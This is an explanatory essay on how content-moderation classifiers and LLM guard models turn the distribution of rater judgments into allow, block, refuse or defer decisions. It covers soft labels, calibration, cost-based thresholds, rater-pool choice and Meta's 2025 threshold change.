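# From Rater Disagreement to a Single Decision: How Automated Judges Allow, Block, Refuse or Defer

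## What the judge reports and what the system must decide

Content moderation means checking what people publish online against a standard of acceptability and acting on what falls short. Large platforms and news sites receive far more posts than their staff can read, so many run a machine-learning classifier on each post and use its score to help decide what to do with it. Companies that offer language models similarly use guard models, which are classifiers that screen a user's prompt or the model's answer and can trigger a refusal. In both settings, the classifier is an automated judge that gives each text a score, and the system's operator chooses a rule that converts the score into an action.

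People disagree about what is rude, hateful or dangerous, and researchers have increasingly built judges that predict how a population of raters would divide over a text. The final decision is still binary, such as whether a post appears or whether a model answers a request.

Suppose a reader comments under a news site's election article, "Anyone who still votes for them is an idiot." The site shows the comment to a hundred raters, and 30 find it unacceptable. Removing it would override the 70 who found it acceptable, while leaving it up means that 30 in every hundred similar readers will see a comment they find unacceptable. The site could also shrink the comment or hide it behind a click, but it would need a rule for when to do that, and the 30% figure alone isn't enough to set one.

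The same problem arises when the text is a prompt to a language model, but the decision affects different people. Removing content stops its author from reaching an audience, while refusing a prompt denies one person help, often in private, and may protect third parties who will never see the exchange.

### From separate labels to a distribution

Each rater gives a label of 1 for an objection or 0 for none. If *k* of *n* raters object, the objection share is *p* = *k*/*n*, here 0.3. The rater distribution is the spread of the raters' answers, and for a yes-or-no question *p* describes it completely. Some public datasets already record shares like this. In Civil Comments, an archive of reader comments, the toxicity label is the fraction of annotators who applied it, according to TensorFlow's catalogue.

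Disagreement is a separate quantity that measures how evenly the raters split. A simple measure is the chance that two raters drawn at random from a large pool give different answers, 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.42 for the election comment and peaks at 0.5 when *p* = 0.5. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses two other measures: the fraction of raters who chose the most popular answer (0.7 for this comment) and the entropy of the distribution. All three measures give the same score to a comment that 70% of raters object to and one that 30% object to, so a system that stored only the disagreement would have no record of which side was larger.

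Developers have traditionally trained judges on the raters' majority vote, a single "hard" label that discards most of this information. The election comment gets a 0, the same label as a comment nobody objects to. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this practice destroys information about how people vary and makes models falsely confident on ambiguous cases. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), written by developers of a working system, also acknowledges that majority voting may conflict with preserving minority opinions.

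The alternative is to train on the distribution itself, the "soft" label. If the model predicts an objection share *q*, the training procedure penalises it by the cross-entropy

L(*q*) = −[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives *q* = *p*, so the penalty on the election comment is smallest when the model predicts 0.3. If the majority label replaces *p*, the penalty is smallest at *q* = 0. Across many similar comments, a model trained on majority labels therefore estimates the probability that most raters object, not the share of raters who object.

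Developers can train a model to predict the share without a special loss function. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes a method that randomly picks one rater's label for each text at the start of every pass through the data, then trains on it as usual. In expectation, this optimises the same objective as training on the soft label. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) instead train one model to predict each annotator's label separately, so developers can see the disagreement in the individual predictions.

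### Why 30% might object

Some of the 30 raters may have misread the comment or clicked without reading. Others may have lacked a fact that would have changed their answer, such as who "them" refers to or whether the writer was quoting someone else to criticise them. And some understood the comment and believe a news site should not carry insults against voters, while the other 70 raters think such insults are part of politics.

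These causes call for different responses, and researchers have sorted them in several ways. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates instructions that leave the right label open from data that do not contain enough information to settle it. The first problem requires better instructions. For the second, the dataset's makers have to reprocess or filter the data. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, where nobody can say whether the text is hate speech without knowing who wrote it. Context can change judgments. In the controlled experiments of *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, the ratio of toxic to non-toxic judgments could differ greatly between control groups.

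We cannot tell from the objection share alone whether raters disagree because of error, missing context or values. If a fraction *e* of raters answers by coin toss and a share *s* of the attentive ones objects, the observed share is *p* = (1 − *e*)*s* + *e*/2. An observed 0.3 is therefore consistent with a careful pool in which 30% object, but also with a pool in which a fifth of the raters toss coins and 25% of the rest object. Missing context can produce the same number. If 30% of raters object because they guess that the writer is attacking a fellow reader, *p* is 0.3 until someone shows them the thread, and then it may jump to 0 or 1. If the raters disagree because of their values, *p* stays at 0.3 however careful and well informed they become.

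More evidence helps, up to a point. A dataset's makers can look at how fast each rater worked, collect the ratings again with the thread shown to raters, or check whether objections cluster within groups of raters. Prabhakaran and colleagues divide the agreement inside a demographic group by the agreement between that group and everybody else. A ratio reliably above 1 means the group shares a perspective. Random clicking would not produce such a ratio, although a shared misunderstanding could.

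Annotators cannot always say why they disagreed. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, annotators reviewed their own disagreements and sorted them into errors, differences of perspective and other kinds. They needed a category for cases that they could not reduce to any of these, and they often found it hard to categorise one disagreement without considering the others. For offensive language, differences in values probably matter most. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports that Sandri and colleagues distinguished sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was dominant there. This finding applies to the field as a whole and cannot show why annotators disagreed about a particular comment.

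### Asking for an opinion or for the application of a rule

To handle subjectivity, *Data Annotation as Measurement* recommends improving the instructions and refining the labels, much as it does for unclear instructions. This works, but it changes what the raters are reporting. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own view, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it.

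Their experiment shows how much the two can differ. They randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Another received detailed guidelines and answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the second question with only a short definition.

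| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed written rule | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

In the control group, a definition alone did not improve agreement, and annotators disagreed over much the same posts as the group that gave its own view. This suggests that people fall back on their opinions where the rule gives little detail. The study is presented as an illustration, with twenty annotators per group and one set of posts, but the gap in agreement is too wide to put down to chance.

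A split therefore means different things under the two methods. When raters apply a rule, a split suggests that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, and the sensible response is to find out which. A split among raters who give their own view may be what the survey set out to find, though Röttger and colleagues concede that it may also be error. The 30 people who object to the election comment gave their own views. If the news site had asked instead whether the comment broke a rule against insulting other commenters, nearly all hundred might have answered no. Readers would still disagree about the comment, but the site would have settled the question when it wrote the rule.

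### A measured distribution

Most datasets have too few raters per item to show the distribution of opinion. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, report that three to five raters per conversation is usual. If 30% of a population objects to a comment, a panel of five drawn at random from it will contain a majority of objectors about 16% of the time, so the label may depend on which raters were chosen.

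DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), an attempt to do better, draws on a corpus of some 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable answer. One part contains 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. The other contains 350 conversations, each rated by all 123 members of a separate American pool. The researchers then dropped 19 of the 123 for poor work, such as suspiciously fast answers or the same label throughout, which left 104 ratings per conversation. With 104 independent ratings, the sampling error on a share of 0.3 is about nine percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level.

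Just over 60% of the remaining ratings in the smaller part were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy, and a single "yes" made the rating unsafe. A stricter rule for counting a rating as unsafe would have produced a lower unsafe share from the same answers.

Trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. They judged 30% of the conversations unsafe where the majority judged them safe, and only 4% the reverse. A system that followed the majority would have allowed that 30% against expert advice. The experts write the guidelines for such evaluations, but the crowd had a different perspective, so the experts are not necessarily right. Still, even when most raters do not object, as with the election comment, the content may be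 unsafe by the company's standards.

Aroyo and colleagues try several measures of disagreement but do not offer a rule for turning these measurements into a decision. They write that "more work is needed to determine how this is further translated to decision-making," and that separating sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design also needs more work.

### A score explained as a share of readers

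Perspective API brought predicted shares into everyday use. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the free service in 2017 to score comments for toxicity. It defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. In *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, Jigsaw claims that the service has over 1,000 partners and is used almost two billion times a day.

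The service's home page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, described the score as "the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic." The developer documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, went further, saying that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that "8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic." The training data gave this reading some basis. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) reports that between three and ten crowdworkers labelled each comment, and that if six out of ten called it toxic, the training label was 0.6.

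It is doubtful whether the finished score could be read the same way. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an influential test of language models, treated it as a meaningful probability because Jigsaw had calibrated the model, adjusting its scores to match observed frequencies. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reply that the score corresponds neither to prevalence nor to annotator agreement, since Jigsaw normalised it against a set in which half the comments were toxic. Both statements can be true, because calibration holds only for the mix of texts on which it was done. If a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that a comment is toxic in an evenly divided set, the same score means about a 31% chance on a site where one comment in ten is toxic.

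Human ratings support the same conclusion. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) found that even among comments with scores above 0.9, roughly as many were benign as toxic. They counted a comment as toxic only if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic", which is a stricter standard than whether a rater objects at all, so the comparison is an imperfect test of the eight-in-ten claim. Perspective failed more clearly on the comment "holy shit, you are perfect!", which it scored at 0.83 although the study's raters unanimously found it not toxic at all.

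The customer decided what to do with the score. Coral, a comment system for publishers, had a default threshold of 0.8 in the version described on its page *Toxic Comments*. If a comment scored above the threshold, the software warned the author and invited a revision. If the revised text still scored too high, it went to a moderator. With an accurate score of 0.3, the election comment would have appeared at once under this default, but another publisher could have held it back by setting the threshold at 0.25.

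Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will run only until 31 December 2026 and that customers will get no direct help migrating. It explains that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor's score to reflect how much people agree. The publisher could then trust the 30% as a measurement, but would still have to decide how to act on it.

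### Four choices between the score and the action

The most visible choice is the threshold *t*, the objection share at which the system blocks or refuses. The system allows the election comment at *t* = 0.5 and blocks it at *t* = 0.25. A principled way to choose *t* starts from how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Before applying the threshold, an operator has to choose the raters. The 30% figure comes from one pool of a hundred people, and a pool of the voters the comment insults might produce 60%. Some methods, such as jury learning, let the operator specify whose judgments the model should predict.

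The system may also defer, passing the comment to a human reviewer instead of deciding itself. This takes the reviewer's time and makes the author wait. Deferral needs limits, because a site that sends every contested comment to a reviewer has automated little of its moderation.

Someone has to choose all of these settings. On a news site, that could be the publisher, the moderators of a section, or each reader for their own screen. For a language model, it could be the developer or the deployer, which is the organisation that builds the model into a product. If the publisher sets *t* at 0.5, a reader who would have chosen 0.25 sees the comment without having had any say in the setting.

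## Setting the threshold from the costs of each mistake

A news site can make two mistakes with a comment. It can allow one that it should have blocked, at a cost *A*, or block one that it should have allowed, at a cost *B*. Suppose for the moment that the objection share *p* is also the probability that the comment ought to come down. Allowing it then costs *A* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, an expected cost of *Ap*. Blocking it costs *B* with probability 1 − *p*, an expected cost of *B*(1 − *p*). Blocking is cheaper when

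*Ap* > *B*(1 − *p*).

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*A* + *B*) > *B*, so the site should block when

*p* > *t*, where *t* = *B*/(*A* + *B*).

At exactly *t* the two actions cost the same, and the usual convention is to block.

If the editors think leaving up a harmful comment is five times as bad as removing a harmless one, then *A* = 5 and *B* = 1, and the threshold *t* is 1/6, or about 0.167. Allowing the election comment, to which 30% of raters object, has an expected cost of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, while blocking it has an expected cost of 0.7, so the site blocks it. If the editors think the two mistakes are equally bad, *t* is 0.5. The expected cost of allowing the comment drops to 0.3, and the expected cost of blocking it remains 0.7, so the site allows it.

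The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. The verdict on the election comment flips when *A*/*B* is 7/3, so editors who disagree over whether the ratio should be 4 or 6 would still reach the same verdict on this comment. Any threshold *t* also implies a ratio, *A*/*B* = (1 − *t*)/*t*, even if the person who chose it wasn't thinking about costs.

| Threshold *t* | Implied *A*/*B* | Election comment (*p* = 0.3) |
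|---|---|---|
| 0.167 | 5 | Blocked |
| 0.25 | 3 | Blocked |
| 0.5 | 1 | Allowed |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | Allowed |

Coral's default of 0.8 would make sense if letting a toxic comment through were a quarter as bad as stopping an acceptable one. That is hard to believe, because a wrongful stop does little damage when authors get a chance to revise. But Perspective's scores didn't measure the share of raters who object, so the cost ratio in the table may never have applied to this default.

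A single threshold also assumes that a mistake does the same harm whatever the comment. Missing a threat does more damage than missing an insult. With *A* = 50 for threats, their threshold falls to about 0.02, so a site that screens for both needs two thresholds. The formula takes the values of *A* as inputs, and someone with the authority to choose them has to supply them.

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, uses the same rule to audit a cheap moderation model. The derivation depends on treating the share of raters who judge an item toxic as the probability that it is toxic, which Yadav warns is a modelling choice.

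### What the objection share stands for

Some rules have a correct answer. A comment either contains a private person's home address or it doesn't, so a rater can be wrong. For these rules, the share of raters who say yes isn't the probability that the answer is yes. Suppose that a rater objects to 80% of the comments that break the rule and to 20% of those that don't, that raters err independently, and that half the comments under review break the rule. Each objection multiplies the odds of a violation by four, and each "no" divides them by four. Two objections from five raters give odds of one to four, which is a probability of 0.2, although the raw share is 0.4. Thirty objections from a hundred raters give odds of one to 4⁴⁰. The comment almost certainly doesn't break the rule, yet a site that put the raw share of 0.3 into the formula with costs of 5 and 1 would block it.

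Real raters often make the same mistake, for instance when none of them has seen the thread, so the true odds would be far less extreme. A site can avoid this modelling by having a careful reviewer settle a sample of comments with a share near 0.3 and using the fraction that broke the rule as *p*.

With the election comment, by contrast, there may be no fact for the raters to get wrong. If they represent the site's readers, about 300 of every thousand readers will object, and the site isn't taking a chance on being wrong. *A* becomes the burden on one reader who objects, and *B* the loss to one reader who would rather have the comment up. The rule then compares a burden of 5 on each of 300 readers with a loss of 1 to each of the other 700. Yadav similarly argues that a share of 0.5 reflects a contested value judgment, not a 50% chance that removal would be objectively wrong.

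The arithmetic is the same under both readings, but paying for more ratings to settle a comment makes sense only if there is a true answer.

The formula adds up burdens without accounting for who bears them, which matters over many decisions. Honest errors about facts affect different people from one comment to the next, but when readers differ in values, the same 30% could lose every time. At *t* = 0.5, a united minority of that size can never get a comment removed by its objections alone, while at *t* = 0.167 it can get any comment removed. Per-user thresholds would let the objectors hide the comment without taking it away from the other 700 readers.

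These costs also leave out the author's loss. That loss doesn't shrink as more readers object, so the site could add a fixed cost *F* for silencing someone. It then blocks when *Ap* > *B*(1 − *p*) + *F*, and the threshold *t* becomes (*B* + *F*)/(*A* + *B*). With *F* = 1 and the original costs of 5 and 1, *t* rises to 0.333 and the election comment stays up. Even this modest cost reverses the decision, which is a reason to distrust any threshold based only on costs to readers.

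### Rules that use more of the distribution

A yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish a reader who winces from one who feels threatened. In some datasets, raters grade severity instead. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) uses Instagram comments that raters graded as mild, moderate or severe bullying. The raters' instructions gave "You're an idiot, why would you do that?" as an example of mild bullying and counted attacks on personal beliefs as moderate. The election comment could plausibly be graded mild or moderate.

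In an invented example, raters score two items from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as bad as possible). All of them give the even item 30. For the split item, 30% of raters give 100 and the rest give 0, so its mean is also 30.

| Rule | Even item | Split item |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 30 | 30 |
| Share of raters at 50 or above | 0% | 30% |
| Share of raters at 25 or above | 100% | 30% |
| Block if two-thirds of raters are at 25 or above | Block | Allow |
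| Mean score among the most affected tenth | 30 | 100 |

A site that uses the mean must treat the two items alike. If it instead uses the share of raters who scored an item 50 or above, and keeps its threshold of 0.167, it blocks the split item and allows the even one. If it uses the two-thirds rule, it allows the split item and blocks the even one. The outcome therefore depends on which rule the site chooses, even before anyone has argued about *A* and *B*.

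Most of these rules amount to assumptions about how harm grows with an item's rating. If harm is proportional to the rating, the mean rating is enough to measure it. If harm grows with the square of the rating, the even item causes 900 units of harm per reader and the split item causes 3,000. If harm begins only at some level of severity, the relevant measure is the share of raters who put the item above that level.

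The supermajority rule rests instead on a burden of proof that protects authors from a vocal minority. In the cost formula, a two-thirds requirement means counting a wrongful block as twice as bad as a wrongful pass.

The rule based on the most affected tenth protects the people a comment hurts most. Finance uses the same measure, called expected shortfall, for the worst outcomes of an investment. The rule is fragile because, in a pool of a hundred, ten raters who dislike an author can get anything the author writes removed, and a few careless raters can do so by accident. In one DICES pool, more than a tenth of the raters had to be dropped for poor work. The rule also works poorly with small pools, since a tenth of five raters is less than one person.

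The share above a severity line is probably the easiest rule to defend. The derivation still holds, because *p* becomes the share of people whom the comment would seriously harm, and mild annoyance no longer counts as an objection. But someone must still choose the line, and moving it from 25 to 50 changes the even item's share from 100% to 0%.

### Too few raters

A measured share is an estimate, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* independent raters. If two of five raters object, the share is 0.4 and its standard error is about 0.22. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.85, which includes nearly every threshold a site might choose.

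Small panels cause the most error when the threshold is low. With five raters, the smallest possible share of objectors above zero is 0.2, so at *t* = 0.167 a single objection blocks the comment. If only 5% of the population objects to a comment, a panel of five will include at least one objector about 23% of the time, and if 10% objects, about 41% of the time. The editors chose 0.167 to protect readers from harm, but with panels this small they would also remove many comments that hardly anybody minds. Estimating a share of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 84 raters, far more than most sites could pay for.

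A cheaper remedy is to combine the ratings with what the site already knows. Because the cost of allowing a comment rises linearly with *p*, the decision depends only on the expected value of *p* given all the evidence. Uncertainty alone is no reason to raise or lower *t*, but the raw share from a small panel is usually a poor estimate of that expected value. Suppose that a tenth of readers object to a typical comment on the site, and that the site gives this rate the weight of ten ratings. If one of five raters objects, the estimate is 2/15, or 0.133, and the site keeps the comment. If two object, the estimate rises to 3/15, or 0.2, and the site removes it. A trained judge can supply this background estimate from the text itself, if its estimates are accurate.

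### A judge whose shares are wrong

If a judge is calibrated, an average of about 30% of raters object to the comments for which it predicts a share of 0.3. Suppose a miscalibrated judge predicts 0.3 for comments to which only 15% of raters object. If wrongly allowing a comment costs 5 and wrongly blocking one costs 1, the site blocks these comments at an expected cost of 0.85 each, although allowing them would cost 0.75. Real errors can be far larger. In Yadav's audit, an average of only 49% of raters had called a comment toxic when the model scored it 0.97. At *t* = 0.5, a site using the raw score would block a typical comment of this kind, while a site using the raters' share would narrowly allow it.

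If the judge exaggerates consistently, the site can either correct the scores or move the threshold to the raw score that corresponds to a true share of *t*. Neither remedy works if the same raw score corresponds to a true share of 10% for sarcastic comments and 60% for plain insults.

Bisharat and colleagues tested the limits of a correction applied after training. Their corpus holds 106,618 comments from 430 Instagram threads. Five crowd workers labeled each comment, either with a severity level or as not bullying. At least three of the five saw bullying in 11,310 comments, and the researchers kept the 9,553 of these on which one severity level had more votes than any other. All five workers chose the same level for only 4.1% of the comments kept.

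The researchers trained language models to read a comment and the five before it, then predict how the workers' labels divided among the three levels. They measured the error with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted and actual shares. If three workers say moderate and two say severe, a model that predicts 100% moderate scores 0.32, and a perfect prediction scores 0. They tested each model only on threads it hadn't seen in training.

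Five labels are a small sample, so even a model that predicted exactly how the whole pool of workers would split couldn't match those labels perfectly. A simulation estimated this minimum error at 0.069. The experiments started from a model trained on majority labels and added one improvement at a time.

| Step | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels, no correction | 0.294 | 0% |
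| One number that softens overconfident scores | 0.182 | 50% |
| A richer correction, also fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| A 12-number correction fitted to the workers' splits | 0.144 | 67% |
| Retraining on the splits, plus the correction | 0.137 | 70% |
| Floor set by having only five labels | 0.069 | 100% |

Dividing the model's internal scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities produced half of the possible improvement. Retraining improved the result slightly in each of five runs with different random seeds. The 12-number correction worked almost as well when fitted to just one label per comment, with a score of 0.146, so a site that has paid for only one rating of each comment could still use it.

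Ordinary accuracy would have shown almost none of this. The model trained on majority labels scored 0.685 on a measure of agreement with the majority label, and the model trained on the splits scored 0.696. Before correction, their Brier scores were 0.294 and 0.155. A company comparing the models only by accuracy would see no reason to prefer either, although a threshold on the predicted share would work much better with the model trained on the splits.

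In the replications, the single number achieved 63% of the possible improvement on a dataset about irony, but only 27% on one about abuse aimed at chatbots. The 12-number correction added nothing in either case. Bisharat and colleagues say the single number achieved most of the possible improvement on all three datasets, but 27% is well under half. On all three datasets, correcting a finished model achieved far more than retraining it.

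It is less certain how much this helps at the threshold. The two corrected models differed on the most likely severity level for 19% of comments, but on whether a comment was severe for only 2%. The retrained model had no advantage on the 487 severe comments, where a missed case does the most harm. A model's uncertainty identified the comments that would divide people barely better than chance, and correcting the scores didn't change that. When the researchers set aside the 30% of comments that most needed human review, choosing them by the workers' true disagreement made the automatic decisions on the rest no more accurate than choosing them by the model's own confidence. Good calibration over thousands of comments therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate for a single comment.

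It can also hide differences between groups of raters. In the irony dataset, the majority verdict among women differed from the majority verdict among men on 26% of items. Preserving the split brought predictions closer to both groups' labels, but the model was still less accurate for women than for men, by about the same margin as before.

The experiment also doesn't test the decision that matters most to the news site, which is whether a comment is over the line at all. It kept only comments that a majority had called bullying and ignored any "not bullying" labels on them, so it tested only grades of severity. A comment that 30% object to would rarely have been included. The comments date from 2013 to 2015, and the researchers advise against fully automated enforcement with their models. For a site choosing between thresholds of 0.167 and 0.5, the study is good evidence that a low-effort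 correction is worth trying, but weak evidence about how accurate the result will be at those shares.

### Choosing which errors to make

Douek (2021) argues in *Governing Online Speech* that the largest platforms can't judge every post correctly. Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, not counting spam, fake accounts, or posts it checked and left up. At that volume, even a very low error rate produces many mistakes. Better software changes the errors but doesn't eliminate them, and for any given tool, catching more violations means removing more innocent posts. Platforms must therefore decide what error rates are reasonable and which kind of error they prefer. They make these decisions when they design the system, before they have seen the posts.

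Douek's example is Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020, meant to stop profiteering. The automated system also blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospital staff, while some scammers' advertisements got through. Loosening or tightening the system would have reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a site receives 10,000 comments, each of which either breaks its rule or doesn't. A calibrated judge estimates a 5% chance of breaking the rule for 9,000 comments, a 30% chance for 800 and an 80% chance for 200.

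| | *t* = 0.167 | *t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments blocked | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrongly blocked | 600 | 40 |
| Violations missed | 450 | 690 |
| Share of blocks that were right | 40% | 80% |
| Total cost if *A* = 5, *B* = 1 | 2,850 | 3,490 |
| Total cost if *A* = *B* = 1 | 1,050 | 730 |

If a missed violation is five times as bad as a wrongful block, the lower threshold does less total harm, even though most of its blocks are mistakes. We can't tell which column describes the better system without knowing how bad each kind of mistake is.

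American constitutional law has made this choice for the state, and Douek argues that it puts nearly all the error on one side, because courts tolerate harmful speech to avoid punishing protected speech. In the cost formula, *B* is then very large and *t* is close to 1. Douek wants platforms to weigh the harms on both sides and to be much more candid about their error rates. *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (Klonick, 2023) recounts that, in a later article, Douek criticises the standard scholarly picture of moderation for focusing too much on high-profile decisions about individual posts.

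One objection is that free speech is an individual right, so a platform shouldn't sacrifice one person's lawful post to improve an average. Douek replies that no legal system guarantees an accurate decision, and that burdens of proof and limits on resources already determine who suffers from errors. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because even a court that decides a case wrongly has heard it first. Another objection is that smaller platforms would make the problem manageable. Douek answers that the same volume of speech would still exist, spread over more sites.

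I find the core of the argument hard to reject, because even a platform that refuses to choose a threshold has chosen to allow everything. But the argument shows only that there must be some ratio of *A* to *B*, not what the ratio should be. In practice, decisions also depend on more than one number. *Probably Speech, Maybe Free* (Ananny, 2019) treats probability as one of the logics behind platforms' regulation of speech. In a passage that Douek quotes, the likelihoods it lists include that enough users flag a post, that moderators apply the rules evenly, and that a filter crosses its threshold.

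Platforms have openly changed which kind of mistake they would rather make. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube sent human moderators home and relied more on software. They warned that this would cause more mistakes, mainly wrongful removals. Douek reads the decision as a judgment that moderating too little would have been worse.

### Meta's change of threshold in 2025

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved in the opposite direction, announcing that it would require much higher confidence that a post broke the rules before its automated systems removed it. The systems would also concentrate on severe violations. Raising *t* this way amounts to giving wrongful removals more weight. Meta relaxed its hate speech rules at the same time, so the results don't show the effect of the threshold alone.

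Meta has since published figures for enforcement precision, the percentage of removals that were correct, and prevalence, an estimate of the share of all views that are of violating content. A higher threshold should raise both. On the invented site, raising the threshold doubled precision and increased the share of violations among the comments left up from 5% to 7%.

| Period | Wrongful removals | Violent and graphic content on Facebook (prevalence) |
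|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | No figure in this series | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by about half | 0.09% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by over 75% since the change | Increased |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook, above 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Broadly stable, apart from a brief doubling of false positives after a bug | 0.15–0.16% |
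| Second quarter of 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) presented the early results as a success: mistakes had halved, and prevalence was largely unchanged for most kinds of violation. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* listed violent content and bullying and harassment among the exceptions. Meta acknowledged the trade-off more openly in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), which attributed a further rise in violent content on Facebook to the changes made to reduce mistakes. The company said it had taken steps to limit the rise.

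Violent content's share of Facebook views about tripled between the end of 2024 and mid-2026, but much of that increase may have other causes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increases largely to new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples used to estimate prevalence. The fall in the fourth quarter followed adjustments to detection software, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to world events. It also credits large language models with closing gaps in enforcement against nudity, whose prevalence on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in half a year. A better judge can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, which changing the threshold cannot do.

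The precision figures look good but are hard to interpret. Meta first published them for the third quarter of 2025, so there is no figure from before the change to compare them with. Precision is also an average over all removals, most of which may be easy cases, while the threshold matters for the doubtful ones. We therefore can't infer from a precision of 91% what ratio of costs Meta has in mind. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, which could still mean up to a hundred million wrongful removals for every hundred billion posts.

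SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, objects that Meta makes fewer mistakes partly because it looks for fewer violations. The early figures are open to this criticism because they included the number of mistakes but not the number of removals. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that Meta also halved the amount of harmful content it removed automatically. If mistakes and removals both fell by half over the same set of posts, the share of removals that were wrong did not change.

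Ynetnews also describes an outside study of abusive comments aimed at American lawmakers. After the change, hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 to 39,900. Meta's prevalence figures could stay almost flat despite such a rise because they average over everything users view, and comments aimed at a few hundred politicians are a small part of that. But the study covers one unusual group in a period when American politics was also changing, so we can't tell from it how much of the increase came from the higher threshold.

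## How the choice of raters changes the verdict

The 30% objection rate for the election comment is also an average, and one group of raters may react very differently from the rest. Suppose 20 of the site's hundred raters are voters whom the comment insults, and 80% of them object, compared with 17.5% of the other raters. The insulted voters then make 16 objections and the others make 14, which gives the original 30.

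If the site gives the insulted voters a fraction *w* of the votes, the objection share becomes

*p* = 0.8*w* + 0.175(1 − *w*) = 0.175 + 0.625*w*.

| Raters | *p* | Verdict at *t* = 0.5 | Verdict at *t* = 0.167 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pool as it stands (*w* = 0.2) | 0.30 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Equal seats (*w* = 0.5) | 0.49 | Allowed | Blocked |
| 60% of seats for the insulted voters | 0.55 | Blocked | Blocked |
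| The insulted voters alone | 0.80 | Blocked | Blocked |

At a threshold of *t* = 0.5, the site removes the comment once raters from the insulted group cast 52% of the votes. At *t* = 0.167, it removes the comment whatever the mix of raters, because even the other raters object slightly more than 16.7% of the time. With two groups, the choice of raters can change a verdict only if the threshold lies between the groups' objection rates.

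Editors can also count the same harm twice if they lower the threshold for removing insults because insults hurt the people they target, and then give those people extra seats on the rater panel for the same reason.

People sometimes rate posts about their own group as less toxic than outsiders do. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 6,822 machine-written posts about groups such as Muslims, women and Asian people. Three members of the group discussed and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, although with so few raters some of that must be chance. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people. A site that uses more raters from targeted groups may therefore remove fewer comments about some of those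 groups.

### What majority voting decides by default

Even a site that never considers its raters depends on the people who labelled its judge's training data, where a majority vote usually settles each label. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined the effect in HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and disagreed on nearly half of the posts used for training. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) were split only between hateful and offensive. On a platform that removes hate speech but allows offensive speech, a single rater's vote could decide what happens to such a post.

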